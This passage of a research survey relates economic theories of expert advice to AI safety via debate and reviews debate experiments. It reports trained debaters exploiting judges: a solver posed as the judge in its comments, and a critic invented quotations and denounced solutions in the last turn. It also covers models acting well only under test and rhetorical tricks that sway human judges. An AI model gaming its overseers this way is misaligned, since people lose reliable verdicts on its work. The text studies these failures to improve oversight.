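Some economic models do limit the judge's reasoning or attention. Collina and colleagues, discussed in the next section, study a boundedly rational user of AI advice. In *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2019), the judge reasons perfectly, but attention takes effort. If it takes enough effort, the judge does best to learn from only one of two competing experts. If that expert held something back, the judge could switch to the other, who is still offering everything. So in one equilibrium, the experts provide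 as much information as the judge would have chosen to acquire. By contrast, when the experts must spend resources to show evidence, competition can make them reveal less, so whether a rival helps can depend on who bears the burden.

Debate can't rely on this threat to switch, since the judge usually needs to hear both debaters to find out what is wrong with either case.

### Debaters who learn the judge's weaknesses

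Training makes a judge's errors more serious. An argument that wrongly persuades the judge does little harm if debaters happen to use it once in a thousand debates. But training reinforces whatever wins, so the debaters may learn to use it in every debate. Kenton and colleagues think that exploiting the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless designers restrict the players. Their own restriction, which limited critiques to 150 words at most, also kept the critic from explaining subtle points.

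Supporters of debate can reply that the opponent has an incentive to expose such tricks. Some of Kenton and colleagues' results support this. When they made the judge weaker, the solver learned more quickly to exploit it, but an extra round of debate offset this.

This reply requires the judge to get something right after the opponent has spoken. Suppose the judge in the prime-counting debate is convinced that 91 is prime. There are 25 primes from 1 to 100, but Alice says 26 and includes 91. Bob can steer the dispute to 91, but the judge will side with Alice unless Bob does more. If Bob adds that 91 is 7 × 13, the judge can do the multiplication and correct the mistake. This works because Bob can explain the error in terms the judge understands. If the judge couldn't multiply, or refused to reconsider, Bob would lose despite knowing the answer.

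The judge must also be more willing to accept true objections than false ones. A dishonest debater can accuse an honest opponent of using jargon or hiding a fallacy. If the judge believes true and false accusations equally often, both sides will make them and the judge will learn nothing. But a judge can also be too stubborn to accept true objections. Kenton and colleagues used correct answers to train a critic to persuade the judge, but the critic learned slowly. They think the judge may have been too noisy and stubborn.

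Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetorical tricks work on people. They wrote debates about detective stories in which one side argued for the real culprit and the other for an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's arguments to include one of four tricks:

- restating early information so that it would anchor the judge's view;
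- using logical fallacies;
- adding jargon;
- making the argument longer.

In a study of 369 people, the tricks shifted verdicts towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. The study included only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical attempt might have less effect.

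The study doesn't test whether opponents can expose tricks, because Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent couldn't point out that an argument was padded or fallacious. The results do suggest that judges would miss many tricks without help, since only 30% of participants correctly identified the side using one. Those participants chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the trick may have protected them, but Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, so some people may have been more willing to see bias in a side they had already rejected.

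Participants were also right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Such a large effect of speaking order would be a warning sign by Kovařík and Carey's test. But Liu and colleagues used only four stories and never reversed the speaking order within a story, so the difference may come from the stories.

Kovařík and Carey suggest holding a second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but they warn that this debate could be harder to judge than the original question. Some forms of manipulation can also work even after the opponent points them out. A debater might threaten or bribe the judge, and a judge who believes the debater can follow through may give in, even if it can't.

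## Commitment and the choice of equilibrium

Judges can make threats too. In Krishna and Morgan's game with a rebuttal, the engineer doesn't exaggerate because she expects the minister to overspend badly if she insists on a false figure. If she expected a milder response, she might exaggerate. Many results about advice similarly depend on what the players expect of each other and on whether any of them can commit in advance.

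### One good equilibrium or a guarantee

When economists prove that full revelation is possible in a cheap-talk game, they usually mean that at least one equilibrium is fully revealing. Babbling is always an equilibrium too, so anyone who builds an oversight system on such a theorem needs another reason to expect the fully revealing equilibrium.

Debate theorists usually want more than this. Kovařík and Carey, for example, require that every equilibrium lead to a true answer. With zero-sum rewards, a debater who plays an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed at least its equilibrium payoff whatever the opponent does, so it doesn't have to guess which equilibrium the opponent is playing. But this guarantee on the payoff doesn't ensure a true answer, because a debater's chance of winning can stay at one half even when both debaters tell the same lie.

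Later protocols are designed to provide a guarantee for honest play. Suppose Alice claims that the accounts of 100 departments are all correct, but one department's accounts are wrong and the judge has time to check only one department. Wherever Alice puts the error, Bob has a strategy that picks that department. A Stackelberg equilibrium relies on such replies, since one player moves first and the other responds to that player's strategy. But no single choice of department works against every strategy Alice could use. If Bob learns to pick department 17, Alice can move the error to department 18, and training could continue this way for a long time.

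If Bob picks a department at random, he doesn't need to know anything about Alice. He catches a single error only 1% of the time. But if her claim is false only when at least 25 departments are wrong, he catches a false claim at least 25% of the time, wherever the errors are. Li and colleagues get their dominant strategy in much the same way, which is why their protocol rejects conclusions that a single error could overturn.

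| What the theorem establishes | Example | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Some equilibrium informs the judge | Krishna and Morgan's game with a rebuttal | The players settle on another equilibrium, such as babbling |
| Every equilibrium leads to a true answer | Kovařík and Carey's test for debates | Training doesn't reach an equilibrium |
| Every dishonest strategy has a good reply | Prover-estimator debate | The second debater doesn't learn the right reply |
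| One honest strategy works against any opponent | Li and colleagues' protocol | Training doesn't find the strategy, or a true claim is too fragile to qualify |

### Unexpected messages and binding rules

An equilibrium also has to specify what the judge would believe if someone departed from it, and theorists can often choose whatever belief would deter lying. In the rebuttal game, if the engineer insists on 0.10 after the official has said 0.05, the equilibrium requires the minister to believe that the right share is 0.217.

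A judge who can commit to a rule doesn't need the strange belief. The minister could announce that she will spend 0.217 in this situation and then do so even if she thinks it is too much. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou, 2021) cites work by Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk showing that a judge who can commit can get experts to reveal facts they all know.

Commitment can help even with one expert. When the engineer wanted a tenth of the fund more than the right share, the minister's average squared error was about 0.031. If the minister instead binds herself to spend whatever the engineer requests, the engineer asks for a tenth of the fund too much, and the squared error is at most 0.01. The promise has to be binding because, once the minister hears the request, she knows the right share and wants to cut the budget by a tenth of the fund. An engineer who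 expected the cut would ask for more.

Debate protocols generally assume a judge that sticks to the rules. Li and colleagues' judge must rule against Alice if her conclusion is too sensitive to errors, even if she has made none. If the judge could choose its ruling after the debate, it might check a few of her claims, find nothing wrong and side with her. Alice would then have little reason to avoid fragile arguments.

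A developer can make the rules binding by using an AI judge that training doesn't update, as Kenton and colleagues did. Human judges may depart from their instructions when following them seems unfair. However, a fixed judge's weaknesses are also fixed, so the debaters have time to learn them.

### Experts who commit to what they will reveal

The experts may be the ones who can commit. In Bayesian persuasion, an expert chooses a test and commits, before anyone knows the result, to report it. The judge knows how the test works and interprets the result correctly.

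*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives a courtroom example. The judge initially thinks the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and acquits if guilt and innocence are equally likely. The defence lawyer commits to a test that reports "innocent" for every innocent defendant and for half of the guilty ones. After that report, the chance of guilt is one half, so the judge acquits. The judge therefore acquits two thirds of defendants, although only one third are innocent, and is right no more often than by convicting everyone.

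In the flood example, the judge does much better when the engineer can commit, because she would choose to bind herself to exact reports. This holds even for an extremist engineer, who reveals nothing in cheap talk. The judge's gain comes entirely from commitment, without any competition between experts.

Adding competitors does not always bring out more information. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) describes two companies that each sell a drug. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy that drug only if it is more likely than not to work. Each company can either reveal nothing or show every patient whether its own drug would work for them. The table gives the share of all patients who buy a company's drug.

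| | Rival reveals nothing | Rival reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company reveals nothing | 25% | 40% |
| Company reveals | 20% | 34% |

Each company does better by revealing nothing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore stay silent and each sells to 25% of patients, although each would sell to 34% if they agreed to reveal everything. If each company can also test its rival's drug, mutual silence is no longer an equilibrium, because a company that exposed its rival's failures would raise its own share from 25% to 40%. Full revelation then becomes an equilibrium.

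Gentzkow and Kamenica identified the condition that separates the two cases. Whatever the others reveal, each expert must be able to bring about alone any more informative outcome that the experts could produce together. If this condition holds, collusion can never leave the judge better informed than competition, whatever the experts want. If collusion did produce more information than some equilibrium, at least one expert would prefer the collusive outcome and could bring it about by revealing the missing information, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. If the condition fails, collusion is more informative than competition for some preferences.

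Two debaters who have read the same documents and can quote any part of them come close to meeting the condition, but debaters who hold separate evidence do not. Yet separate evidence made honest reporting possible in the sealed-envelope example. So before deciding whether to divide the evidence between the debaters, a designer has to know whether the judge can check their reports.

Even under this condition, there can be several equilibria. If two experts have access to the same evidence and both reveal everything, neither can undo the other's disclosure, so full revelation is an equilibrium even when both would prefer secrecy. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that nobody can drown out useful information with useless messages, and that the experts act simultaneously. If they take turns, each may keep quiet to avoid provoking further disclosures.

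### Cross-checking in place of commitment

Experts who cannot commit to telling the truth may still report as if they could. Atakan and colleagues study two experts who want the same thing. Each publicly chooses an investigation, privately sees the result and reports to the judge, who cannot check the report. In one equilibrium, both experts do as well as they would if they could commit.

In the main example, a claim initially has a 45% chance of being true. The experts' favourite investigation moves that chance to either 30% or 60%, with equal probability. A lone expert could not report the result credibly, because whichever result it saw, it would want the judge to believe the other. Two experts can both run the investigation and see the same result. If their reports match, the judge believes them. If the reports differ, the judge knows that one expert has lied but not which one. The judge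 then treats the chance as 40% and chooses a compromise between the available actions. Whichever result the experts saw, they both prefer the action that follows two honest reports to this compromise, so neither lies.

The judge's belief is also easier to accept than the one Battaglini objected to, because it lies between the two reported results, as it might for someone who couldn't tell which expert to trust.

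But the judge learns only what the experts chose to investigate. In this example, they would not report honestly on a conclusive investigation, because a definite answer would lead the judge to the response they like least. The game also has babbling equilibria, and the honest equilibrium fails if the experts can agree on the same lie. Atakan and colleagues extend the result to a second expert who is biased in the same direction as the first, but less strongly. If the experts had opposing biases, the judge would need a compromise that deters both, and there may not be one.

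An overseer could try this by giving two copies of a model the same test logs, asking each for a separate report, and discarding the work if the reports conflict. Both copies must see the same logs, because otherwise honest reports based on different evidence could conflict, and the conflict would look like a lie.

### AI models that favour different products

Collina and colleagues use commitment to study a market of AI models that may each be badly misaligned with their user. In their version of the courtroom, both lawyers care somewhat about the truth. The prosecutor gets 2 for the conviction of a guilty defendant, 1 for the conviction of an innocent one and 0 for any acquittal. The defence lawyer gets 2 for the acquittal of an innocent defendant, 1 for the acquittal of a guilty one and 0 for any conviction. The judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, so the judge's payoff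 is always the sum of the lawyers' payoffs.

If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing because the judge convicts by default. The defence lawyer uses the misleading test described above, and the judge's average payoff is 5/3. This outcome is not stable once the lawyers respond to each other. Full revelation would raise both the judge's payoff, to 2, and the sum of the lawyers' payoffs, so at least one lawyer must gain from it. In this example, the prosecutor's payoff would double from 2/3 to 4/3.

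The general condition allows for many models and an imperfect fit. Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a in state y, and Uᵢ(a, y) the payoff of model i. There must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and state

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

In other words, some weighted average of the models' goals, shifted by a constant, must come within ε of the user's goal. No single model's goal has to be close to the user's, and the user doesn't need to know the weights.

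Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor who consults models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are two companies, and each model's utility from a prescription is the benefit to the patient, plus 0.3 if its sponsor makes the drug. The average of the two utilities is the patient's benefit plus 0.15, whichever drug the doctor prescribes. The sponsors' influence cancels out, so ε is zero.

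The fit is worse if some patients need no drug. Neither model gets a bonus when the doctor prescribes nothing, so the average is biased towards drugs by 0.15, and the best choice of c leaves ε at 0.075. Both models may then have an incentive to hide that a patient would do slightly better untreated, like the two building contractors who kept quiet when neither bank needed a wall. A third model, sponsored by an insurer and given a bonus of 0.3 when the doctor prescribes nothing, would make the fit exact again.

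The models commit to rules for how they will respond in any conversation. The user learns these rules, questions the models and then acts. The first theorem applies when a perfectly aligned model could show the user her best action.

1. Take any equilibrium. Any one of the models could switch to showing the doctor the best treatment.
2. The doctor would then choose that treatment, whichever model had switched.
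3. No model gains by switching, because the models are in equilibrium.
4. The weighted average of the models' payoffs therefore wouldn't rise either. This average is within ε of the doctor's payoff both before and after the switch, so the doctor would gain at most 2ε.

The doctor is therefore already within 2ε of the best possible result in every equilibrium. This is much stronger than showing that one good equilibrium exists.

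The second theorem concerns a less calculating user, who honestly reports her current estimates and is more likely to choose an action the better it looks, but doesn't always choose the best one. Small differences in what she learns then cause only small differences in what she does, so an aligned model needs only to give her good estimates. The theorem also assumes that what the user knows and what the models know are substitutes, so that having one makes the other less valuable. With two actions and a 1% chance of failure, the published bound requires about 600 trillion rounds of conversation to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 in the user's estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1. Real conversations may converge much faster, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

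In the third theorem, the user tests all the models and then relies only on the best one, as a company might after a trial period. This version requires no assumptions about what each party knows. A model would win the contract by offering what a perfectly aligned model would offer, and the result would be the same whichever model did so. The user again gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned model would give her.

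### How this differs from debate

Debaters rewarded only for winning don't satisfy Collina and colleagues' condition. Their payoffs depend on the verdict and not on the truth, so the same holds for any weighted average of them. If the judge gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the closest weighted average still differs from the judge's payoff by 0.5. The theorem then guarantees only that the judge's payoff is within 1 of the best result, which is already true of any payoff between 0 and 1.

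Opposed advisers can still reveal everything if they can commit to tests. Suppose a prosecutor and a defence lawyer care only about the verdict. The defence lawyer would gain from a conclusive test if the judge were about to convict a defendant who might be innocent, and the prosecutor would gain from one if the judge were about to acquit a defendant who might be guilty. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* gives a general result of this kind, though Collina and colleagues point out that it requires a different best decision for every possible state. In cheap talk, where they cannot commit, the same two lawyers would tell the judge nothing, so it matters a great deal whether AI models can really commit.

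Collina and colleagues argue that commitment is possible with AI models, because developers train a model at great expense and then release it with fixed weights. But the theorems also require the user to know how the model behaves in each state, which she can't infer from its weights being fixed. She can learn it from the model's record only if she eventually finds out what was true. Even then, a model that recognised when users were testing it could behave well during the trial period and differently afterwards. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that they assume correct beliefs and equilibrium play, and that advice from AI agents that change over time may be closer to cheap talk.

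### Evidence for the market condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether combinations of models fit a user better than single models do. They had a language model score 1,000 ethical scenarios and treated its scores as the user's preferences. They then collected scores from 100 versions of the model with reworded instructions. The best weighted combination had about 52% less squared error than the best single version. When average human film ratings stood in for the user, the reduction was about 75%, but an unweighted average of the versions' film ratings did worse than the best single version. Combinations of nine language models' survey answers also matched individual people's answers better than any one model did.

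These tests measure average error, whereas ε is the largest error over all actions and states. A combination can fit well on average and still have a large error on a rare but important decision. A model's film ratings are also weak evidence about what its developer would try to persuade users to do.

If models are misaligned only through independent random errors, a large enough group will meet the condition, but it may have to be very large. With 10 actions and 100 states, Collina and colleagues' formula requires about 2,120 models to ensure, with 95% probability, that a simple average has an ε of at most 0.05. Choosing the weights well could reduce that number. Errors that the models share would not average out, however many models there were.

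They also computed equilibria for small markets of up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and in most cases did significantly better with two providers than with one. Each provider was represented by a table of payoffs, so the simulations don't show whether trained language models would find these equilibria.

Two follow-ups examine what happens when there are many users or no competition. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), Collina, Goel and colleagues found that a similar guarantee holds for users with different goals if providers can tailor their models to each user. If every user must get the same model, providers can reveal essentially nothing in some equilibria, because a provider may withhold information from everyone to avoid helping some users do things it dislikes.

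Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, consider a single AI adviser that can commit. The user wants to answer a list of yes-or-no questions correctly, while the adviser wants as many "yes" answers as possible. When the adviser does what is best for itself, it closes at most half the gap between the user's unaided score and a perfect one. A user who would get 7 out of 10 right without advice can therefore expect at most 8.5 with it. If the answers are independent, the user gains nothing.

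### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

All these theorems describe play that is already in equilibrium. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies how debaters could reach an equilibrium by playing repeatedly. It measures progress by regret, which is how much more a player would have won by using the best single strategy in every round. If both players' average regret shrinks towards zero in a zero-sum game, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

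Debate is hard to learn in this way because a 1,000-bit statement can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ forms, far too many for standard methods that consider every option. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that each debater has an oracle, a procedure that finds the best response to everything the opponent has done so far. Earlier work had shown that such an oracle is not enough in general for efficient learning. It is enough if the oracle can add random noise to the payoffs before choosing. Regret then grows with the logarithm of the number of statements. Ignoring constant factors, average regret for 1,000-bit statements would fall to 0.1 after about 69,000 debates and to 0.01 after about 6.9 million.

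Noise helps partly because it makes a debater less predictable. A debater that always used whichever argument would have worked best so far would give its opponent time to prepare a reply. In small experiments with language models, Chen and colleagues found that adding noise improved debate outcomes in some settings.

Their method also limits a second kind of regret, which is a debater's regret at not having replaced one particular statement with another every time it came up. This matters if the debaters' interests are not fully opposed, because play then approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which neither debater gains by departing from its part even after learning what that part is. The debaters need not be honest in such an equilibrium, and if they share an aim, their coordination may serve it.

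The setting of these results differs from the training of real debaters in two large ways. First, the guarantee applies to play averaged over the whole history, while a developer normally releases the final model. If Alice and Bob keep switching among the 100 departments in response to each other, their average behaviour may be close to random checking even though Bob's latest strategy is easy to beat. Second, the results rely on an oracle. A model in training has no such procedure and might never try the winning reply, which is why Buhl and colleagues ask for guarantees about exploration.

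How serious such gaps seem depends partly on how hard one thinks alignment is. Irving, now chief scientist of Resolution, discussed scalable oversight with the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky at a conference in August 2026, and gustaf (2026) published the exchange as *Transcript*. Yudkowsky said he expects "superalignment", the alignment of AI far more capable than people, to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. If Yudkowsky is right, developers may be unable to establish that a trained debater is playing the honest strategy, even with a sound proof that this strategy wins.

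A developer can at least look for evidence that training has not reached an equilibrium, for example by freezing a trained debater and training new opponents against it. If one of them learns to win more often than the equilibrium allows, the frozen debater's strategy was not an equilibrium strategy. If none does, that is weaker evidence that the strategy was an equilibrium one, because the new opponents may have missed the same winning arguments as the old ones.

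## What experiments with human and AI judges show

Most experiments on debate cannot test equilibrium play, because the researchers prompted language models to argue for an answer but did not train them to win. They are better tests of two other assumptions, that the judge can check the claims that matter and that it makes good use of what it hears.

Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. This comparison can make debate look better than it is. If the consultant is right half the time, a judge who always believes it will also be right half the time, so debate only has to beat 50% accuracy. Julian Michael, who worked on several of these studies, said in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the AI judge in one earlier experiment believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Open consultancy, in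 which the consultant chooses which answer to defend, is a fairer comparison. How well the judge would have done without help also matters.

The early results varied with what the judge could see. In 2023, Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a story that the debaters could read and quote from but the judge could not see. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. In 2024, Khan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without help, while AI judges were right 76% and 48% of the time. Later that year, Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding problems that the judge could read in full. On those problems, judges were not consistently more accurate after a debate than when they answered directly.

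### When the judge can see everything

In the story experiments, debaters could help just by finding the right passage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate's advantage weakened when judges could read the passage themselves, which suggests that some of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than better checking. But an overseer may have all the evidence and still be unable to tell whether an AI system's work is sound.

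The experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* are closer to that situation. A strong model wrote answers to 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles. A weaker model saw each problem and answer and judged whether the answer was right. In consultancy, the strong model also argued for its answer. In debate, a critic based on the same model said whether it agreed, and why. The score gave equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a judge could not do well by approving everything.

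The table shows how much higher the score was under debate than under consultancy. The last column shows how often the judge had worked through the problem itself when its verdict was correct.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge did its own check (consultancy → debate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
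| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong answers that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers it rejected hardly changed. Approving a wrong answer is the more harmful error in training, because it rewards the model for bad work. But the size of the gain depended partly on the judge's prompt, and a simpler prompt reduced the first pair's gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

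In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Once these judges had heard from a critic, they also did much less checking of their own and tended to summarise what it said. Theories of debate mostly assume that the judge either cannot check an argument or checks the disputed step. These judges could do some checking but did less when another model seemed to have done it for them. Since both problems appeared in the same two pairs, the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

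A single critique produced nearly all the benefit. In the successful pairs, adding rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. Rebuttal achieves far more in Krishna and Morgan's model, but there it works through the experts' incentives, and the models in this experiment were not learning from any reward. The critic was also free to agree with the answer, and both sides could win. The experiment therefore supports asking for an independent second opinion, but it did not test whether opposed interests make that opinion more useful.

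Researchers use programming problems and logic puzzles because a program can check the answers, but suitable questions are still hard to find. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a 2026 update to this work that adds mathematics problems, reports that machine-generated answer keys were often wrong, which led the researchers to abandon three sets of questions. Evidence from tasks with less clear-cut answers is scarce. A research note from November 2026 found little or no gain from debate in spotting flawed research.

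### A few checks can make matters worse

In a small 2026 test, a judge did worse when it could check some of the debaters' claims. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three fictional worlds, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. Both debaters had a page-long description of the world. The judge could not see it, but could ask another model a limited number of yes-or-no questions about whether the description supported a claim.

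| Questions allowed | Wrong verdicts, 70B judge | Wrong verdicts, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

Each figure comes from 318 debates. In a smaller set of 39 debates, the 70B judge made no mistakes when it could ask 20 questions.

When the larger judge went wrong after a check, it was usually because the model answering its questions had rejected a true claim. In one debate, the judge asked whether the description said that a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment but not whether it was disputed, and the model answered no. The smaller judge more often confirmed something that was true but irrelevant, and then trusted the rest of the dishonest debater's case.

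A better checking tool would fix the larger judge's usual problem. The smaller judge's mistake came more from the rules, which let the judge choose what to check. Under cross-examination, the opposing debater chooses, and an honest debater has no reason to use the judge's only check on a true statement by the other side. The test did not include this arrangement, so it is unknown whether it would have prevented these errors.

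The larger judge's 1.9% error rate with no checks might also be higher against a trained debater. The judge knew nothing about these worlds, so it could rely only on how the arguments read. That may be enough to catch a model that has only been told to lie, but training could teach a debater to make false arguments read as well as true ones.

### Judges with beliefs of their own

People often come to a debate with opinions about the subject. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether factual claims about the disease were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. Participants answered before and after three rounds of questioning either two opposed GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o consultant,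 all of which had relevant sources to cite. There were 448 sessions of each kind, and most people took part in several.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was clear for mainstream judges, but the 4.7-point difference for sceptics was not statistically significant.

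The consultancy sessions also offer rough evidence that the truth is easier to argue for. When the judge was wrong at first and the consultant argued for the right answer, the judge switched 75% of the time. When the judge was right at first and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge still switched 51% of the time. Mainstream judges moved from a right answer to a wrong one less often in debate, in 8.6% of debates compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions.

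People's confidence was also more realistic after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, which is zero for a judge who is always certain and right. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. People were still overconfident after both, especially when they said they were more than 80% sure.

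Carro and colleagues chose less familiar subjects, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. They arranged the groups so that about half of the judges began with a false general belief about the subject. In the debate experiment, each person judged only one debate, in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended assigned statements, one true and one false. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a consultant, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

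The debate group started lower than the consultancy group, so some of its gain may have come from people who guessed wrongly the first time and then guessed again. An accuracy of 57.6% is also not much better than chance, so a developer who used verdicts like these as rewards would often reward falsehoods. The debates were short, with three turns of at most 100 words per side, and longer ones might have helped more.

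One remedy is to use only the verdicts that judges are confident about. Among people who had seen a debate on the question they were answering, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75.0% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. However, this would discard nearly three quarters of the verdicts.

Combining several people's verdicts also helped. When Carro and colleagues grouped individual judgments and gave more weight to confident judges, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In a separate experiment, discussing the debate with each other did not improve judges' accuracy, which was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion.

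### AI judges

The same kind of debate helped AI judges much less, largely because they already knew many of the answers. Carro and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after the debate. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The researchers created judges that were wrong at the start by instructing models to hold a false general belief. Debate raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro in this role from 3.5% to 20.2%, but lowered that of GPT-5.2 from 16.7% to 5.6%. These figures are hard to interpret because the instructions told the judge to answer from a certain point of view but also to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough. A model that kept the false belief may only have been playing its assigned role.

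Rahman and colleagues had more success with a similar method. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19 were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without such a persona and 70.1% for people. Carro and colleagues suggest that the two studies may differ in how strongly the assigned beliefs overrode the models' existing knowledge. They also suggest that debate may work best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge, though their experiments did not vary this gap directly.

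Panels of AI judges had a weakness that the human groups did not show. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who were right but in the minority gave up the right answer during discussion 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong and in the minority corrected themselves only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, minority judges gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8% of the time. The mixed panels also had more varied personas, so the choice of models may not explain all of the improvement. The improvement still fits the broader finding that copies of one model are poor checks on each other.

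### Whether models argue better for what they believe

Irving and colleagues hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. That depends partly on the debaters, who might do worse when they have to defend something they do not believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, using moral dilemmas and other questions that have no agreed answer, so they measured how persuasive the debaters were rather than whether the judge reached the truth.

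The researchers first asked four models for their own views, repeating and rewording each question, and kept 145 questions that each model answered consistently. The models then debated each other, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winners. In debates where both sides wrote each statement at the same time, each model argued both positions. All four were more persuasive when defending the position they had given as their own.

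Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea behind debate, but the judge's own opinions may explain much of it. When different debaters argued over the same question, Haiku chose the same position 84.5% of the time on average. If the debaters tended to share Haiku's opinions, a debater arguing for its own view was usually also arguing for Haiku's. The debaters also did not seem to write better arguments for what they believed. When another model compared arguments by the same debater, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

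The models also adapted to the judge when they could choose a side. Before some debates, the researchers described the judge as someone likely to disagree with the model's own view. The models then often chose to defend the position this judge would prefer, which they rarely did without a description. A debater who cares only about winning should do this when the judge is biased, but these models had not been trained to win. If both debaters choose the side the judge prefers, the judge hears no argument for the other side.

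When the debaters spoke in turn, Haiku also significantly favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models, which is a warning sign by Kovařík and Carey's test.

### Training debaters to win

A prompted debater may never find the arguments that work best on a particular judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) again used stories that the judge could not read, and trained a language model to win debates against copies of itself. This training made the judge about 4 percentage points more accurate. Training consultants to be more persuasive brought no such gain. Because the researchers assigned the answers, the experiment tested whether judges can recognise the true side when both sides argue better, but not whether debaters will choose to argue for the truth.

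Kenton and colleagues came closer to the original proposal, because their solver chose its own answers. Without a critic, the solver learned crude tricks. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained comments in which it posed as the judge or as a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When the researchers trained a critic alongside the solver, the solver did not develop these tricks, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

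The critic did not become honest. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, correct or not. Late in training, it rarely conceded, and it sometimes attacked trivial ambiguities in a problem's wording. A critic with different instructions learned the same behavior. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often made up quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. If the solver could reply, the judge focused more on the mathematics.

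One would expect this of a debater with an assigned answer, since the critic gained nothing by admitting that the solver was right. A program could catch the invented quotations, but exaggerated complaints about skipped steps would be harder to detect.

Kenton and colleagues also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate even though the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. In one early run of this kind, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and then denounce it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. A solver can still improve despite this, as long as right answers win more often than wrong ones. Developers might accept a misleading critic if they only want better answers, but not if they also want to rely on the judge's verdicts.

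### Whether the critic needs training

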